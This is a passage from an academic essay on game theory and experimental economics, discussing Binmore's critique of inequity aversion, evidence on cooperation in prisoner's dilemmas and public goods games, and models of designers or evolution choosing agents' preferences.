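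He accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few will sometimes make large ones. But he denies that newcomers to a game are maximising a utility function, and explains their cooperation another way.

### Norms learned in other games

People who expect to keep meeting can cooperate for selfish reasons, because anyone who defects today can be punished tomorrow. By the *folk theorem* of repeated games, many patterns of behaviour, including cooperation, can be equilibria in such games. A community has to settle on one of them, and Binmore thinks that social norms evolved to do this, as what he calls *equilibrium selection devices*. In a laboratory, the way the game is presented reminds people of a situation they know, and they follow the norm that belongs to it. That norm makes sense in the repeated game of everyday life, but it need not be an equilibrium of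 the laboratory game.

Binmore's best example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a *public goods game* among the Orma of Kenya. Each player receives some money and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Players get back less than one coin for each coin they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The Orma contributed 58 per cent of their money on average. Ensminger's research assistants had immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as a school. Villagers enforce contributions to a harambee, but nobody could punish free riders in the experiment. Ensminger suggested that the game had prompted the Orma to behave as they do in a harambee. If so, Binmore argues, the repeated game already explains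 whatever could be explained by a utility function that makes the Orma generous.

This account predicts that people who play a one-shot game many times, with a new partner each time, will gradually learn that following the norm earns them less there and move towards an equilibrium. Binmore says that somewhat more than half of people cooperate in their first prisoner's dilemma. He cites 1995 surveys by John Ledyard and David Sally as finding that 90 per cent of participants in public goods games end up contributing nothing. Binmore and Shaked, in *Experimental Economics*, give similar figures for the prisoner's dilemma, with about 90 per cent of people defecting after some ten trials.

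Other work supports the direction of the change more firmly than the exact numbers. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, agree that the "vast majority" of players in public goods games without punishment end up as complete free riders, and their 1999 article lists many such experiments. The starting level of cooperation varies much more. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which a lone defector got 7, a lone cooperator got 1, and each player got 2 if both defected. About 23 per cent cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 3 each, and about 60 per cent did when it paid 6. "Somewhat more than half" is true of some prisoner's dilemmas and false of others, and a theory of first-time play has to explain the difference. A norm that simply told people to cooperate would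 not explain it, because the norm would have to take account of how much cooperation achieves or how much it costs.

### Why contributions fall

The fall in contributions is strong evidence that most people are not unconditional altruists, since an altruist who put enough weight on others' payoffs would keep contributing regardless of what others did. But it does not show that everyone was selfish all along, because in Fehr and Schmidt's model a few selfish players can be enough to stop inequity-averse players from contributing.

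Woodward (2008), in *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics*, reads the evidence similarly. He thinks typical groups contain substantial shares of both selfish people and *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate with those who have cooperated or whom they expect to cooperate, even when it costs them money. Part of his evidence is that contributions tend to recover when a group starts a fresh series of rounds, and to rise when cooperators can choose to play together. People who had learned that free riding pays would have no reason to start contributing again, but people who had stopped because others were not contributing might give them another chance. Binmore could reply that the fresh start triggers the old norm again, but he would then have to explain why ten rounds of learning wore off so quickly.

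Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, offer a third explanation, that being generous or honest might lose its appeal with repetition. Similarly, someone who chooses ten times in a row between money and a slice of chocolate cake will probably want the cake less by the tenth choice, but nobody would say they had learned that they never liked cake. Eckel and Gintis propose leaving hours or days between rounds, which should remove this effect but not the effect of learning.

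Sequential choices are better evidence of people's preferences, because the second player need not fear being cheated. Eckel and Gintis cite an experiment by Toko Kiyonari and colleagues in which many people preferred to cooperate, especially when they were guaranteed that the other player would. Schneider and Shields describe a study by T. K. Ahn and colleagues in which people were more likely to cooperate when they moved second, after a partner who had cooperated, than when both players moved at once. A selfish player would defect in either case. The people who switched to cooperating faced a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs, but their choices fit the assurance game that inequity aversion and conditional fidelity both produce.

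In some public goods games, players can also pay to reduce the earnings of free riders. With this option, contributions no longer decline, and some players still pay to punish in the last round, when it can't benefit them. Binmore replies that a little anger is enough to explain this. In a model by Jakub Steiner, players punish only the worst free rider and share the small cost, and the threat keeps everyone contributing. Eckel and Gintis object that in experiments a large fraction of players usually punish, rather than a few slightly angry people, and that Steiner's equilibrium requires long chains of reasoning that real players are unlikely to follow.

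### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Inequity aversion is the natural case on which to try Binmore's test, because its formula has only two weights, α for being behind and β for being ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt used one set of values for several games. In 1999 they assumed a population of four types:

| Share of people | α (dislike of being behind) | β (dislike of being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
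| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

They chose these values to match results from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In rich countries, proposers offer 30 to 40 per cent on average, the most common offer is half, and responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time.

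In a 2005 pamphlet, Avner Shaked said that Fehr and Schmidt had not calibrated their model on this game. The problem is clearest for the proposer. Giving away one more cent costs the proposer a cent and narrows the lead by two cents, which is worth 2β cents to someone who dislikes being ahead. Anyone with a β above one half therefore offers an equal split, so the offers cannot distinguish a β of 0.51 from one of 0.95. Binmore says that Fehr and Schmidt used information they should have denied themselves when they picked 0.6. He quotes an earlier reply in which they said that the value "seemed more plausible to us", and adds that it fits the other games better than the alternatives.

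The choice of β can change whether a player is predicted to cooperate. In the version of Charness's game where mutual cooperation pays 3, a player who defects against a cooperator has a utility of 7 − 6β. If β is 0.6, this is 3.4, so the player defects. If β is 0.9, it is 1.6, so the player would cooperate with a trusted partner. Ultimatum offers are equally compatible with both values.

Fehr and Schmidt answer that they never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. They had called their exercise a crude first test of whether one set of values could be consistent with several games, and they don't mind if their critics call it a "parameterization". This is a fair defence of what they wrote, but it concedes the statistical point. Their results show that one set of values can fit all the games, which is a weaker result than predicting the other games from ultimatum data alone.

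A second charge, from Binmore and Shaked (2010), was that Fehr and Schmidt changed the parameters of their inequity aversion model when new data required it, in three later articles about contracts. In those articles, 60 per cent of people are selfish and 40 per cent have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt reply that they used these values in all three articles, and that they merged the original four types because solving the games with all of them was very tedious. The share of people with a β of 0.6 is 40 per cent in both versions, which supports their explanation, but the share of purely selfish people doubles from 30 to 60 per cent.

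In one of these experiments, an employer could offer a generous wage in advance, or make no binding promise and decide afterwards whether to pay a bonus. The simplified model predicted an average effort of 5.4, an average wage of 15 and an average bonus of 6.2. The observed averages were 5.2 for effort and 15 for the wage, but 10.4 for the bonus. Many employers paid a bonus between nothing and the amount that would have equalised earnings, and some paid it on one occasion but not on another for the same effort. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the model predicts individual behaviour less well than averages. The model's prediction that bonus contracts should outperform generous wages is more impressive, because it holds for any mixture of types and no one could have obtained it by adjusting the mixture.

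The two sides also disagree about what they have settled. Fehr and Schmidt say that Shaked and Binmore withdrew two of Shaked's three original charges. Binmore and Shaked answer that their article includes only some items from a longer list, and that neither reply disputes any of the article's factual claims.

### Trying the formula on a new game

Charness's game offers a further check. In the 1999 population, players who were certain that their partner would cooperate would do the same if their β was above (7 − reward)/6. Nobody meets that condition when the reward for mutual cooperation is 3, but 40 per cent do when it is 4 or 5, and 70 per cent when it is 6. Actual cooperation also rose with the reward, but 23 per cent of real players cooperated when the reward was 3, where the model predicts none.

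Assuming that players are certain their partner will cooperate also favours the model. At a reward of 6, even the players who need the least confidence, those with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, will cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 73 per cent likely to do so. Since at most 70 per cent of this population would ever cooperate, nobody with accurate beliefs would cooperate at this reward or any lower one. The model can therefore account for 60 per cent cooperation only if the players are too optimistic about each other. Practice would correct that optimism, so the model also predicts, as Binmore does, that cooperation should fade. The example doesn't refute inequity aversion in general, because other weights could do better, but it shows how much the explanation of first-round behaviour has to rely on beliefs.

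Economists have also estimated the weights directly. The averages below come from studies that Eckel and Gintis collected.

| People studied | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's four types | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Dutch adults | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Highly educated Dutch adults under 35 | 1.02 | −0.27 |
| Students making offers in a bargaining game | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Students responding to those offers | 0.84 | 0.12 |
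| Students in a contracting game | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Students asked what they would pay for equality | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Every group disliked being behind. The estimates of β vary much more. The negative one would mean that people enjoyed being ahead, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, this is the more serious weakness, because β keeps a player from exploiting a cooperator.

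The larger *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 and the average β was 0.331. Mutual cooperation is stable in Adam and Eve's prisoner's dilemma only if β is at least one third, so a person with the average β would fall just short. An earlier version by Nunnari found that estimates varied widely between studies and between individuals, and changed with the task and the group of people. The averages support the claim that people care about inequality, but Binmore's test requires carrying the weights over to a new game, which is hard if they depend on the task.

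Eckel and Gintis concede that the model has failed strict tests. In three-person games that Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel designed to separate theories of fairness, none of the theories explained more than a fraction of the variation. But Urs Fischbacher and colleagues combined fairness concerns with random mistakes and correctly predicted the direction of every change when they added competition to the ultimatum game. Binmore's claim that these theories have had no genuine success in prediction is therefore too strong, at least by 2009, though they have mostly succeeded in predicting the direction of changes and average behavior.

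It is also hard to predict behavior from norms. In the ultimatum game, any division of the money can be an equilibrium, and the same is true when several proposers compete for one responder. Experiments in four countries found fairly equal divisions in the ultimatum game, but when proposers competed, the responder took practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt derive both results from the same preferences. They object that someone who appeals to norms can choose a different norm for each game after seeing the results, and that a theory compatible with every outcome explains nothing.

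A reply to this objection has to rest on evidence about norms gathered outside the game. In the whaling community of Lamalera in Indonesia, people often offered more than half in the ultimatum game, and responders often rejected even these offers. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, nobody would make such an offer or reject one. Woodward notes that people in Lamalera commonly refuse gifts for fear of the obligations they bring. An anthropologist who knew this could have expected the rejections. Norms can be used to predict behavior, provided that the theorist identifies them before looking at the experimental results.

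Eckel and Gintis agree that norms matter, and think they change how much people value fairness or honesty in a given setting, as well as what people expect of each other. In one experiment they cite, proposers in the ultimatum game offered considerably less when told they had earned the right to the money. They also think responders who reject low offers may be punishing an unfair proposer, since rejections are less frequent when a computer makes the offer, and rare when rejecting leaves the proposer's share intact. Binmore argues that learning in the ultimatum game is slow because every division is an equilibrium, but this doesn't explain why responders are more willing to give up money when it hurts someone who has treated them badly.

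### From one game to the same person's next choice

Woodward describes a dilemma for researchers who use one-shot games to measure the preferences behind everyday cooperation. If people bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory, selfishness may be enough to explain what they do there, since it can explain the habits. If they do not, their behaviour in the laboratory may show a real concern for others but have little to do with why they cooperate elsewhere.

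The evidence suggests that people distinguish one-shot games from repeated ones. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had responders play ten ultimatum games, each against someone new. When future proposers could see a responder's past decisions, most responders held out for higher offers. They evidently understood the value of a reputation, which counts against the idea that people blindly treat every game as a repeated one. But it also makes the one-shot results a poorer guide to repeated dealings. Woodward adds that in everyday life people often deal with someone only once, as when they tip in a restaurant on a trip. People tip night after night in different restaurants, whereas cooperation in the laboratory fades within ten rounds, and a one-round experiment cannot explain the difference.

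He also noted in 2008 that there was little evidence that the same person shows the same concern in different games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) pointed out that most tests had compared how choices were distributed in experiments with different participants. Such a test can succeed even if no individual is consistent. Schneider and Shields had the same people divide money and play several prisoner's dilemmas, and found their social preferences consistent in both tasks. Players cooperated less often when mutual cooperation would earn them 4 and the other player 6 than when it would earn both 4, which fits a dislike of inequality better than a wish for the largest total. The experiment passes Binmore's test for a new game, but because participants received no feedback until the end, it leaves open whether the preferences would last with practice.

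Abrams (2015), in *Accounting for Social Preferences*, responds to the complaint that explaining behaviour by social preferences is circular. He argues that the complaint depends on an ambiguity in how theorists state their view, and that they can remove it by treating a social preference as shorthand for the psychological mechanism that produces the behaviour. It is empty to say that Adam shares because he has a preference for sharing, but researchers can test the claim that he shares because he feels uncomfortable at being ahead, since that feeling has other effects they can look for. This solution fits Hausman's account of preferences as states of mind, but Binmore would have to give up the revealed-preference account to accept it.

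### What would show that people have a fidelity term

Concern about unequal payoffs is poor evidence for a fidelity term, which depends on whether a person has given their word. Someone may also keep a promise for reasons other than fidelity, such as guilt about disappointing the other person, concern for their reputation, or habit.

Guilt is the closest rival explanation. In a definition by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, guilt depends on how far the other person's payoff falls short of what that person expected. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) draw on this definition in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*. Fehr and Schmidt discuss guilt aversion and promises together in their survey, and *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews the evidence on guilt alongside work on how people want to appear to themselves and to others.

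In the promise game, a truster who thinks the promisor will perform with probability *q* expects to receive 2*q*. If he cheats, she gets 0, so her disappointment is 2*q*. Suppose guilt lowers his payoff by *g* for each unit of her disappointment. Cheating gains him 1, so he performs when 2*gq* is greater than 1. With *g* at 1, he performs if she thought it more likely than not that he would. A truster who cares only about money relies on him under the same condition, so he can infer from her reliance that she expected enough, and he performs even if he promised nothing. On this account, a promise works by raising her expectations, while a fidelity term lowers his payoff for the breach itself.

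An experimenter can separate guilt from fidelity by switching partners after people have made their promises. The promisor then faces a truster who is relying on the same promise from someone else, and only he knows about the switch. Her expectations are as high as before, so guilt gives him the same reason to perform, but a fidelity term that covers only his own promises gives him none. The experimenter can also leave the promise in place and tell him that the truster expected very little, which should weaken guilt but leave fidelity unchanged.

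Norms can resemble either motive. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's model, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso set out, people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. Breaking the norm then lowers their utility in proportion to the largest loss that this causes anyone who followed it. In the promise game that loss is 2, so the promisor keeps his promise if his sensitivity to the norm is above one half. Unlike a fidelity term, this penalty disappears if he learns that hardly anyone keeps such promises.

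Experiments need different controls to rule out reputation as the reason people cooperate. In a labour-market experiment by Ernst Fehr and colleagues, workers repaid generous wages with extra effort, which looks like a taste for returning favours. But Binmore found that in 16 of the 26 final rounds where workers had the chance to reciprocate, they made the least effort possible. He shows with a small model that a few people who always reciprocate can be enough to make selfish players imitate them until near the end, though this does not explain the ten final rounds in which workers did reciprocate. A promisor's behaviour in the last round, when nobody can find out whether he broke his word, is therefore much better evidence of fidelity than his behaviour in earlier rounds.

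For each of these motives, the table shows what a promisor would do if that motive were his only reason to keep his word and were strong enough to make him keep it in the ordinary promise game.

| Change to the game | Fidelity term | Guilt | Reputation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truster relies on someone else's promise | cheats | performs | performs if others will blame him | probably performs |
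| She expected him to cheat | performs | cheats | performs | performs |
| Nobody can tell that he cheated | performs | performs | cheats | performs at first |
| He plays many rounds with new partners | performs | performs while trusters still expect it | performs if they can learn his record | cheats more and more |

The last row is less decisive than it looks, because Eckel and Gintis's chocolate cake example also applies to honesty. Someone who makes a promise and gradually starts to cheat may have a fidelity term that weakens with use.

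Experiments that vary the amount of money at stake help show what form a fidelity term might take. Bertrand Munier and Costin Zaharia raised the sum in an ultimatum game from about $7 to 50 times as much. According to Eckel and Gintis, the smallest share that French participants would accept fell only from about 34 per cent to 29, and among Romanians, whose wages were about a tenth as high, from about 18 to 13. A fixed dislike of unfair treatment would have mattered far less at the higher stakes, so this concern seems to grow with the money involved. But when Uri Gneezy raised only the amount people lost by being honest, fewer told the truth, so at least some of his participants did not rank honesty above every other good. If promises work in the same way, such people's fidelity terms are closest to the version that grows with the truster's loss. With that version, the promisor still keeps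 his word when all the stakes rise together, but breaks it when someone offers him enough to do so.

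## Choosing an agent's preferences as a move in a larger game

If some people have a fidelity term and others do not, we can ask whether the term benefits those who have it, and whether anyone who could decide what an agent cares about should include it. Neither question is about how to play a prisoner's dilemma, so the objection that the term changes the game does not settle them.

### Three questions

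People arguing about payoff transformation often confuse three questions. The first is what players should do when their utilities, with every concern counted, are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The second is why people often cooperate when only their material payoffs are ordered that way. The third is how someone could arrange the situation so that people cooperate.

Binmore's objection applies only to claims about what players should do. People's scruples may still explain why they cooperate, and anyone who wants more cooperation is trying to change the game anyway. A government can pay for roads out of taxes, for example, without showing that voluntary contributions are rational.

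A remedy can still fail in other ways. It may cost too much, it may need someone to enforce it, or the people who would have to adopt it may have no reason to.

### Changing the situation or changing the people

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separates a practical problem from a theoretical one. Suppose each person is disposed to do what is better for himself, his family or those he loves, and everyone ends up worse off as a result. The practical problem is how to get people to make the more altruistic choice, and Parfit lists five ways this might happen.

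| How people come to make the altruistic choice | Kind of solution | Is that choice still worse for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The egoistic choice becomes impossible | political | no |
| Their situation changes, so that the altruistic choice is better for them | political | no |
| They change, so that the altruistic choice is better for them | psychological | no |
| They become disposed to make it in any case, and because of this change it is no longer worse for them | psychological | no |
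| They become disposed to make it in any case, although it is still worse for them | psychological | yes |

Parfit says that the first four "abolish the Dilemma", while the last solves the practical problem and leaves a theoretical one. He counts what is good for each person, which may not include everything the person cares about. A promisor who would be miserable if he cheated belongs in the fourth row. One who keeps his word calmly and gets 2 instead of 3 belongs in the fifth, because keeping it leaves him worse off. On Binmore's account, neither is in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would rather keep their word.

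Political solutions can be crude, such as destroying fishermen's nets to stop them from taking too many fish. Penalties do less damage, and one that works perfectly harms nobody, because if every deserter would be shot, there may be no deserters. But few penalties work perfectly. If a country penalises large families, some parents will be penalised, and their children will suffer too.

Among the psychological solutions, Parfit thinks the moral ones matter most because they might solve any dilemma. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride, more altruistic, or Kantian, doing only what they could rationally will everyone to do. Trustworthy people can make a conditional agreement, in which each promises to cooperate provided that everyone else promises too. Each then has a reason to join, because the agreement fails without him. In a large group somebody will probably refuse, so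 an agreement that needs everyone is unlikely to take effect. People reluctant to free-ride would want to join anyway, and if there are enough of them they may not need an agreement at all. But each must first be assured that many others will contribute, and being reluctant to free-ride cannot provide that assurance.

Moral solutions need no enforcement, which helps when a stranger needs help and nobody could catch the people who walked past. But they require changing people, which is harder than changing situations. Political solutions are also difficult to achieve, because a good law benefits everyone whether or not they helped bring it about, so each person may do better by leaving the work to others. Parfit concludes that even political solutions often depend on some people already willing to do their share. He thinks such people exist, and that we need to make their motives stronger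 and more widespread.

Binmore similarly distinguishes external from internal commitments. External commitments include contracts that courts enforce and agreements that people keep for fear of mockery or ostracism. An internal commitment would be part of a player's own nature, like a fidelity term. Binmore says that game theorists consider only external commitments because nobody has adequately explained why internal ones would be evolutionarily stable, meaning that people with them would not lose out to people without them.

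### Binding offers and shared rewards

Players can sometimes change their own situation before they play. In *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players*, Goranko (2012) studies binding offers, in which one player undertakes to pay another a stated amount if the other makes a particular choice. The other remains free to choose. Goranko's example is a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers, but the method works for Adam and Eve too. Suppose Adam offers Eve 1.5 if she cooperates. She now does better by cooperating whatever he does. He still does better by defecting, so he gets 3 and pays her 1.5, and each ends up with 1.5. If Eve makes Adam the same offer, the table becomes:

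| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Adam defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, and when both cooperate the payments cancel out. Any offer above 1 would work, just as any fidelity cost above 1 did, because a player gains 1 by defecting. An offer moves money from one player to the other and leaves the total in every cell unchanged, whereas a fidelity cost lowers the total whenever someone breaks a promise.

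Goranko sets aside the question of whether rational players would make such offers. In this case they would, if each had to choose between offering 1.5 and offering nothing. With no offers each player gets 1, with one offer each gets 1.5, and with two each gets 2, so each does better by making the offer, whatever the other does.

All this depends on the offers being binding. After Eve has cooperated, Adam would gain 1.5 by refusing to pay her, so he has a reason to break an offer that nobody enforces. The technique also is not specific to cooperation. Goranko notes that with large enough offers the players can make any outcome the result of dominant choices.

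Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract, in which each agent commits in advance to hand over a fixed share of its earnings. They look for the largest share an agent can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. Suppose both players in Adam and Eve's game hand over a share *s*. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 2 for cooperating and 3(1 − *s*) for defecting. If the other defects, it gets 3*s* for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other does when *s* is more than one third. The threshold matches the one for altruism, since an agent who keeps two thirds of its own earnings and receives a third of the other's cares about the other's earnings half as much as its own. But here the agent can be entirely selfish, because the contract actually transfers the earnings.

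Willis and colleagues contrast this with a method from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The designer can add a reward for helping others to the reward from the game. This has worked in social dilemmas, but they point out that self-interested, independent agents may have no reason to adopt the added motive.

### Two designers

To see when there would be such a reason, suppose that two designers each build an agent to play the prisoner's dilemma once on the designer's behalf. Each designer receives their own agent's material payoff and cares only about that payoff. The agents promise each other to cooperate before they play. A *faithful* agent has a fidelity term so large that it always keeps its promise, and a *selfish* agent makes the same promise and defects. Neither agent can tell which kind it is facing. The first number in each cell is the first designer's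 payoff.

| | Second designer builds a faithful agent | Second designer builds a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **First designer builds a faithful agent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First designer builds a selfish agent** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The designers face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents were supposed to escape. A selfish agent earns more whatever the other designer builds, so both build selfish agents and get 1 each. Making the fidelity term larger doesn't help, because a faithful agent already keeps every promise. Giving the designers a fidelity term would leave unexplained who chose it and why.

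Suppose that a faithful agent can examine its partner before playing, and that it keeps its promise only if the partner looks faithful. It judges correctly with probability *r*, whichever kind of partner it has. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so an agent's average payoff is 1, minus the chance that it cooperates, plus twice the chance that its partner does. Two faithful agents each cooperate with probability *r*, so each gets 1 + *r*. A faithful agent mistakes a selfish one for a faithful one with probability 1 − *r*, so the selfish agent gets 1 + 2(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*, and the faithful one gets *r*. Two selfish agents get 1 each.

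If the other designer builds a faithful agent, building one too is at least as good as building a selfish one when 1 + *r* is at least 3 − 2*r*. Both building faithful agents is therefore an equilibrium only when *r* is at least 2/3. A designer is indifferent between the two kinds of agent when the other designer builds a faithful one with probability (1 − *r*)/(2*r* − 1). The last column of the table gives this probability.

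| Accuracy of the reading, *r* | Faithful against faithful | Selfish against faithful | Faithful against selfish | Selfish against selfish | Break-even chance that the other agent is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

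When readings are less than two-thirds accurate, the designers' game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When accuracy is between two thirds and 1, the game is an assurance game, and it is still an equilibrium for both designers to build selfish agents. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, a designer who expects the other to build a selfish agent will build one too. The calculation is the same as for Gauthier's translucent cooperators, but here the designers want to know whether the disposition is advantageous, so nobody has to show that the agent acts rationally when it keeps its promise.

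The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs in this table. If cooperating still lowered a player's own payoff by 1 but gave the other player *b* instead of 2, the threshold would be *b*/(2*b* − 1), which is about 53 per cent when *b* is 10 and about 92 per cent when *b* is 1.1. Faithful agents therefore need less accurate readings when cooperation brings a larger benefit, but the readings must always be more than 50 per cent accurate.

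An agent may also be better at avoiding one mistake than the other. As in Gauthier's case, the condition depends on a ratio. It is an equilibrium for both players to build faithful agents when such an agent is at least twice as likely to recognise another faithful agent as to be fooled by a selfish one. Very suspicious agents can meet this condition. For example, an agent could recognise its own kind only 20 per cent of the time, provided selfish agents fool it no more than 10 per cent of the time. But two such agents would get only 1.2 each.

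### Kindness is not enough

Dubey and Tauman (2017), in *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, study a similar choice in which the agents know each other's types. Each player picks a program for a computer that will play a prisoner's dilemma for money. The selfish program values only its own player's money, the altruistic program only the other player's, and the balanced program both equally. Each player loses 3 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 1 and the cooperator loses 12.

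The balanced program cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. It therefore loses 5 against the selfish program, where the altruistic program would lose 12, and loses 3 against the altruistic program or another balanced one. Balance does at least as well as altruism against every program, and better against the selfish one. Once both players rule out altruism, balance does at least as well as selfishness against both remaining programs, and better against the balanced one. Dubey and Tauman conclude that both players choosing the balanced program is more stable than both choosing the selfish one, although each is an equilibrium.

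They assume that any two programs settle on the only equilibrium of the game between them. The game between two balanced programs has two equilibria, however, because each program would also defect if it expected the other to. The result therefore also requires assuming that balanced programs settle on the better equilibrium.

The balanced program's success also depends on the payoffs. Dubey and Tauman require that a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperating alone loses more than the other player gains. In their table, the player loses 7 and the other gains 4. In Adam and Eve's table, the player loses 1 and the other gains 2, so a program that valued both players' payoffs equally would cooperate with everybody, and a selfish program would get 3 from it every time. The balanced program did well because it cooperated only with cooperators, and concern for the other player does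 not have that effect in every game. An agent with conditional fidelity would not reward defectors in either table.

### Agents that only look faithful

So far, the designers have had only two kinds of agent to choose from. A third kind, the impostor, would be selfish but give the same impression as a faithful agent. Faithful agents would cooperate with it with probability *r*, so it would get 1 + 2*r* against them, while a faithful agent gets 1 + *r*. Any designer who expected to meet faithful agents would therefore prefer to build the impostor, so it would no longer be an equilibrium for both designers to build faithful agents at any *r* above zero.

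Faithful agents can still be stable when *r* is at least 2/3, provided that the effort of building an impostor takes more than *r* off a player's payoff and so outweighs the extra gain. When *r* is 0.9, the reduction must be 0.9 or more, which is almost everything that a player stands to gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Binmore's remark that the newspapers are full of successful deceit is really about the size of this reduction. A reading that is 90 per cent accurate for agents whose designers ignored the test may be much less accurate once designers build agents to pass it.

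The promise game is more complicated because the truster can decide how much weight to give her reading of the promisor. Suppose she relies on any promisor who looks faithful and refuses all others. A faithful promisor then gets 1 + *r* on average and a selfish one gets 3 − 2*r*, so a designer of promisors should again build faithful ones when *r* is above 2/3. But if nearly all promisors are faithful, even one who looks selfish is probably faithful, and the truster does better to rely on everyone. A selfish promisor then gets 3 every time, which gives designers a reason to build selfish ones again. With *r* at 0.9, she should ignore a bad reading once more than 90 per cent of promisors are faithful, so most promisors can be faithful, but their share cannot stay above 90 per cent.

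### Evolution in place of a designer

Natural selection or imitation could have a similar effect on human preferences, though nobody chose them in this way. People act on their preferences, their actions bring them material payoffs, and preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common. Economists call this the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with pioneering it in 1992 and also list work by Robert Frank and by Bester and Güth. The approach judges all preferences, including altruistic and spiteful ones, by the material payoffs they bring, so a preference can't spread simply because its owner enjoys having it.

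Much of this work assumes that people know each other's preferences, in which case caring about something other than one's own payoff can increase that payoff. Alger and Weibull mention the ultimatum game, where a proposer may offer more to someone known to dislike inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder with weight α on being behind accepts a share of the money only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α). A selfish proposer who knows that α is 1 will offer a third, while a responder known to be selfish gets almost nothing. The responder who dislikes inequality gets the extra money without having to reject an offer, because the proposer can foresee that they would reject a lower one.

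Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's actual payoffs, some degree of distortion has an advantage over caring about those payoffs alone. But spite can be an advantageous distortion, so the result is no reason to expect evolution to make people kind or faithful.

The advantage disappears when preferences are hidden and people meet at random. If Eve can't see what Adam cares about, his preferences can affect only his own choice, not hers. The preferences that do best then lead him to make the materially best reply to the behaviour he meets. Alger and Weibull cite two papers with this conclusion. In one of them, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that in games with finitely many choices, when preferences are private, stable preferences lead people to play an equilibrium of the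 game in material payoffs.

When nobody can see anyone's preferences, the stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation can still be stable if the material payoffs already form an assurance game. Selection acts on what people do, so it cannot remove a scruple that doesn't change what they do. Someone with a fidelity cost of 0.5 defects in Adam and Eve's game just as a selfish person does, so both kinds earn the same and both can survive.

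Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that a little observability can undo this result, as Pardo (2017) recounts in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*. Even a very rare signal that fully reveals the other person's preferences can destabilise equilibria that would otherwise be stable. Suppose everyone defects, except for a few newcomers who cooperate only when they are certain they are facing one another. They usually defect like everyone else and get 1, but occasionally two of them recognise each other, cooperate and get 2. They never lose by cooperating, so their numbers grow.

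Pardo shows that this depends on the quality of the signal. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable, however often people receive it. (An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse, as in mutual defection.) This is because, in the designers' game, almost every partner is selfish while faithful agents are rare, so faithful agents lose more from even a small chance of being fooled than they gain from occasionally meeting each other. Faithful agents can spread from small numbers if the signal is rare but always correct. If it is frequent but sometimes wrong, they can persist only once they are common.

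### Homo moralis

Preferences need not be visible if people tend to meet others who share them. Alger and Weibull (2013) study a large population in which everyone's preferences are private but matching is *assortative*, meaning that people with the same preferences are more likely to meet. This can happen because people deal with relatives, neighbours, schoolmates or members of the same religion. Their *index of assortativity*, σ, is the probability that a person with a given preference meets someone who shares it, minus the probability that a person without it meets someone who has it, in the limit where one of the population's two preferences is rare. The index is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each kind meets only itself.

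They find that evolution favours people who are partly selfish and partly moral, whom they call *homo moralis*. The utility of such a person who chooses *x* when the other chooses *y* is:

*utility = (1 − κ) × payoff from x against y + κ × payoff from x against x*

The second payoff is what the person would get if the other made the same choice. Its weight, κ, is called the *degree of morality*. A person with κ = 0 cares only about their own payoff, while a person with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which is close to Parfit's Kantian solution. Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity.

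In Adam and Eve's game, the utilities of a player with degree κ are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 2κ |
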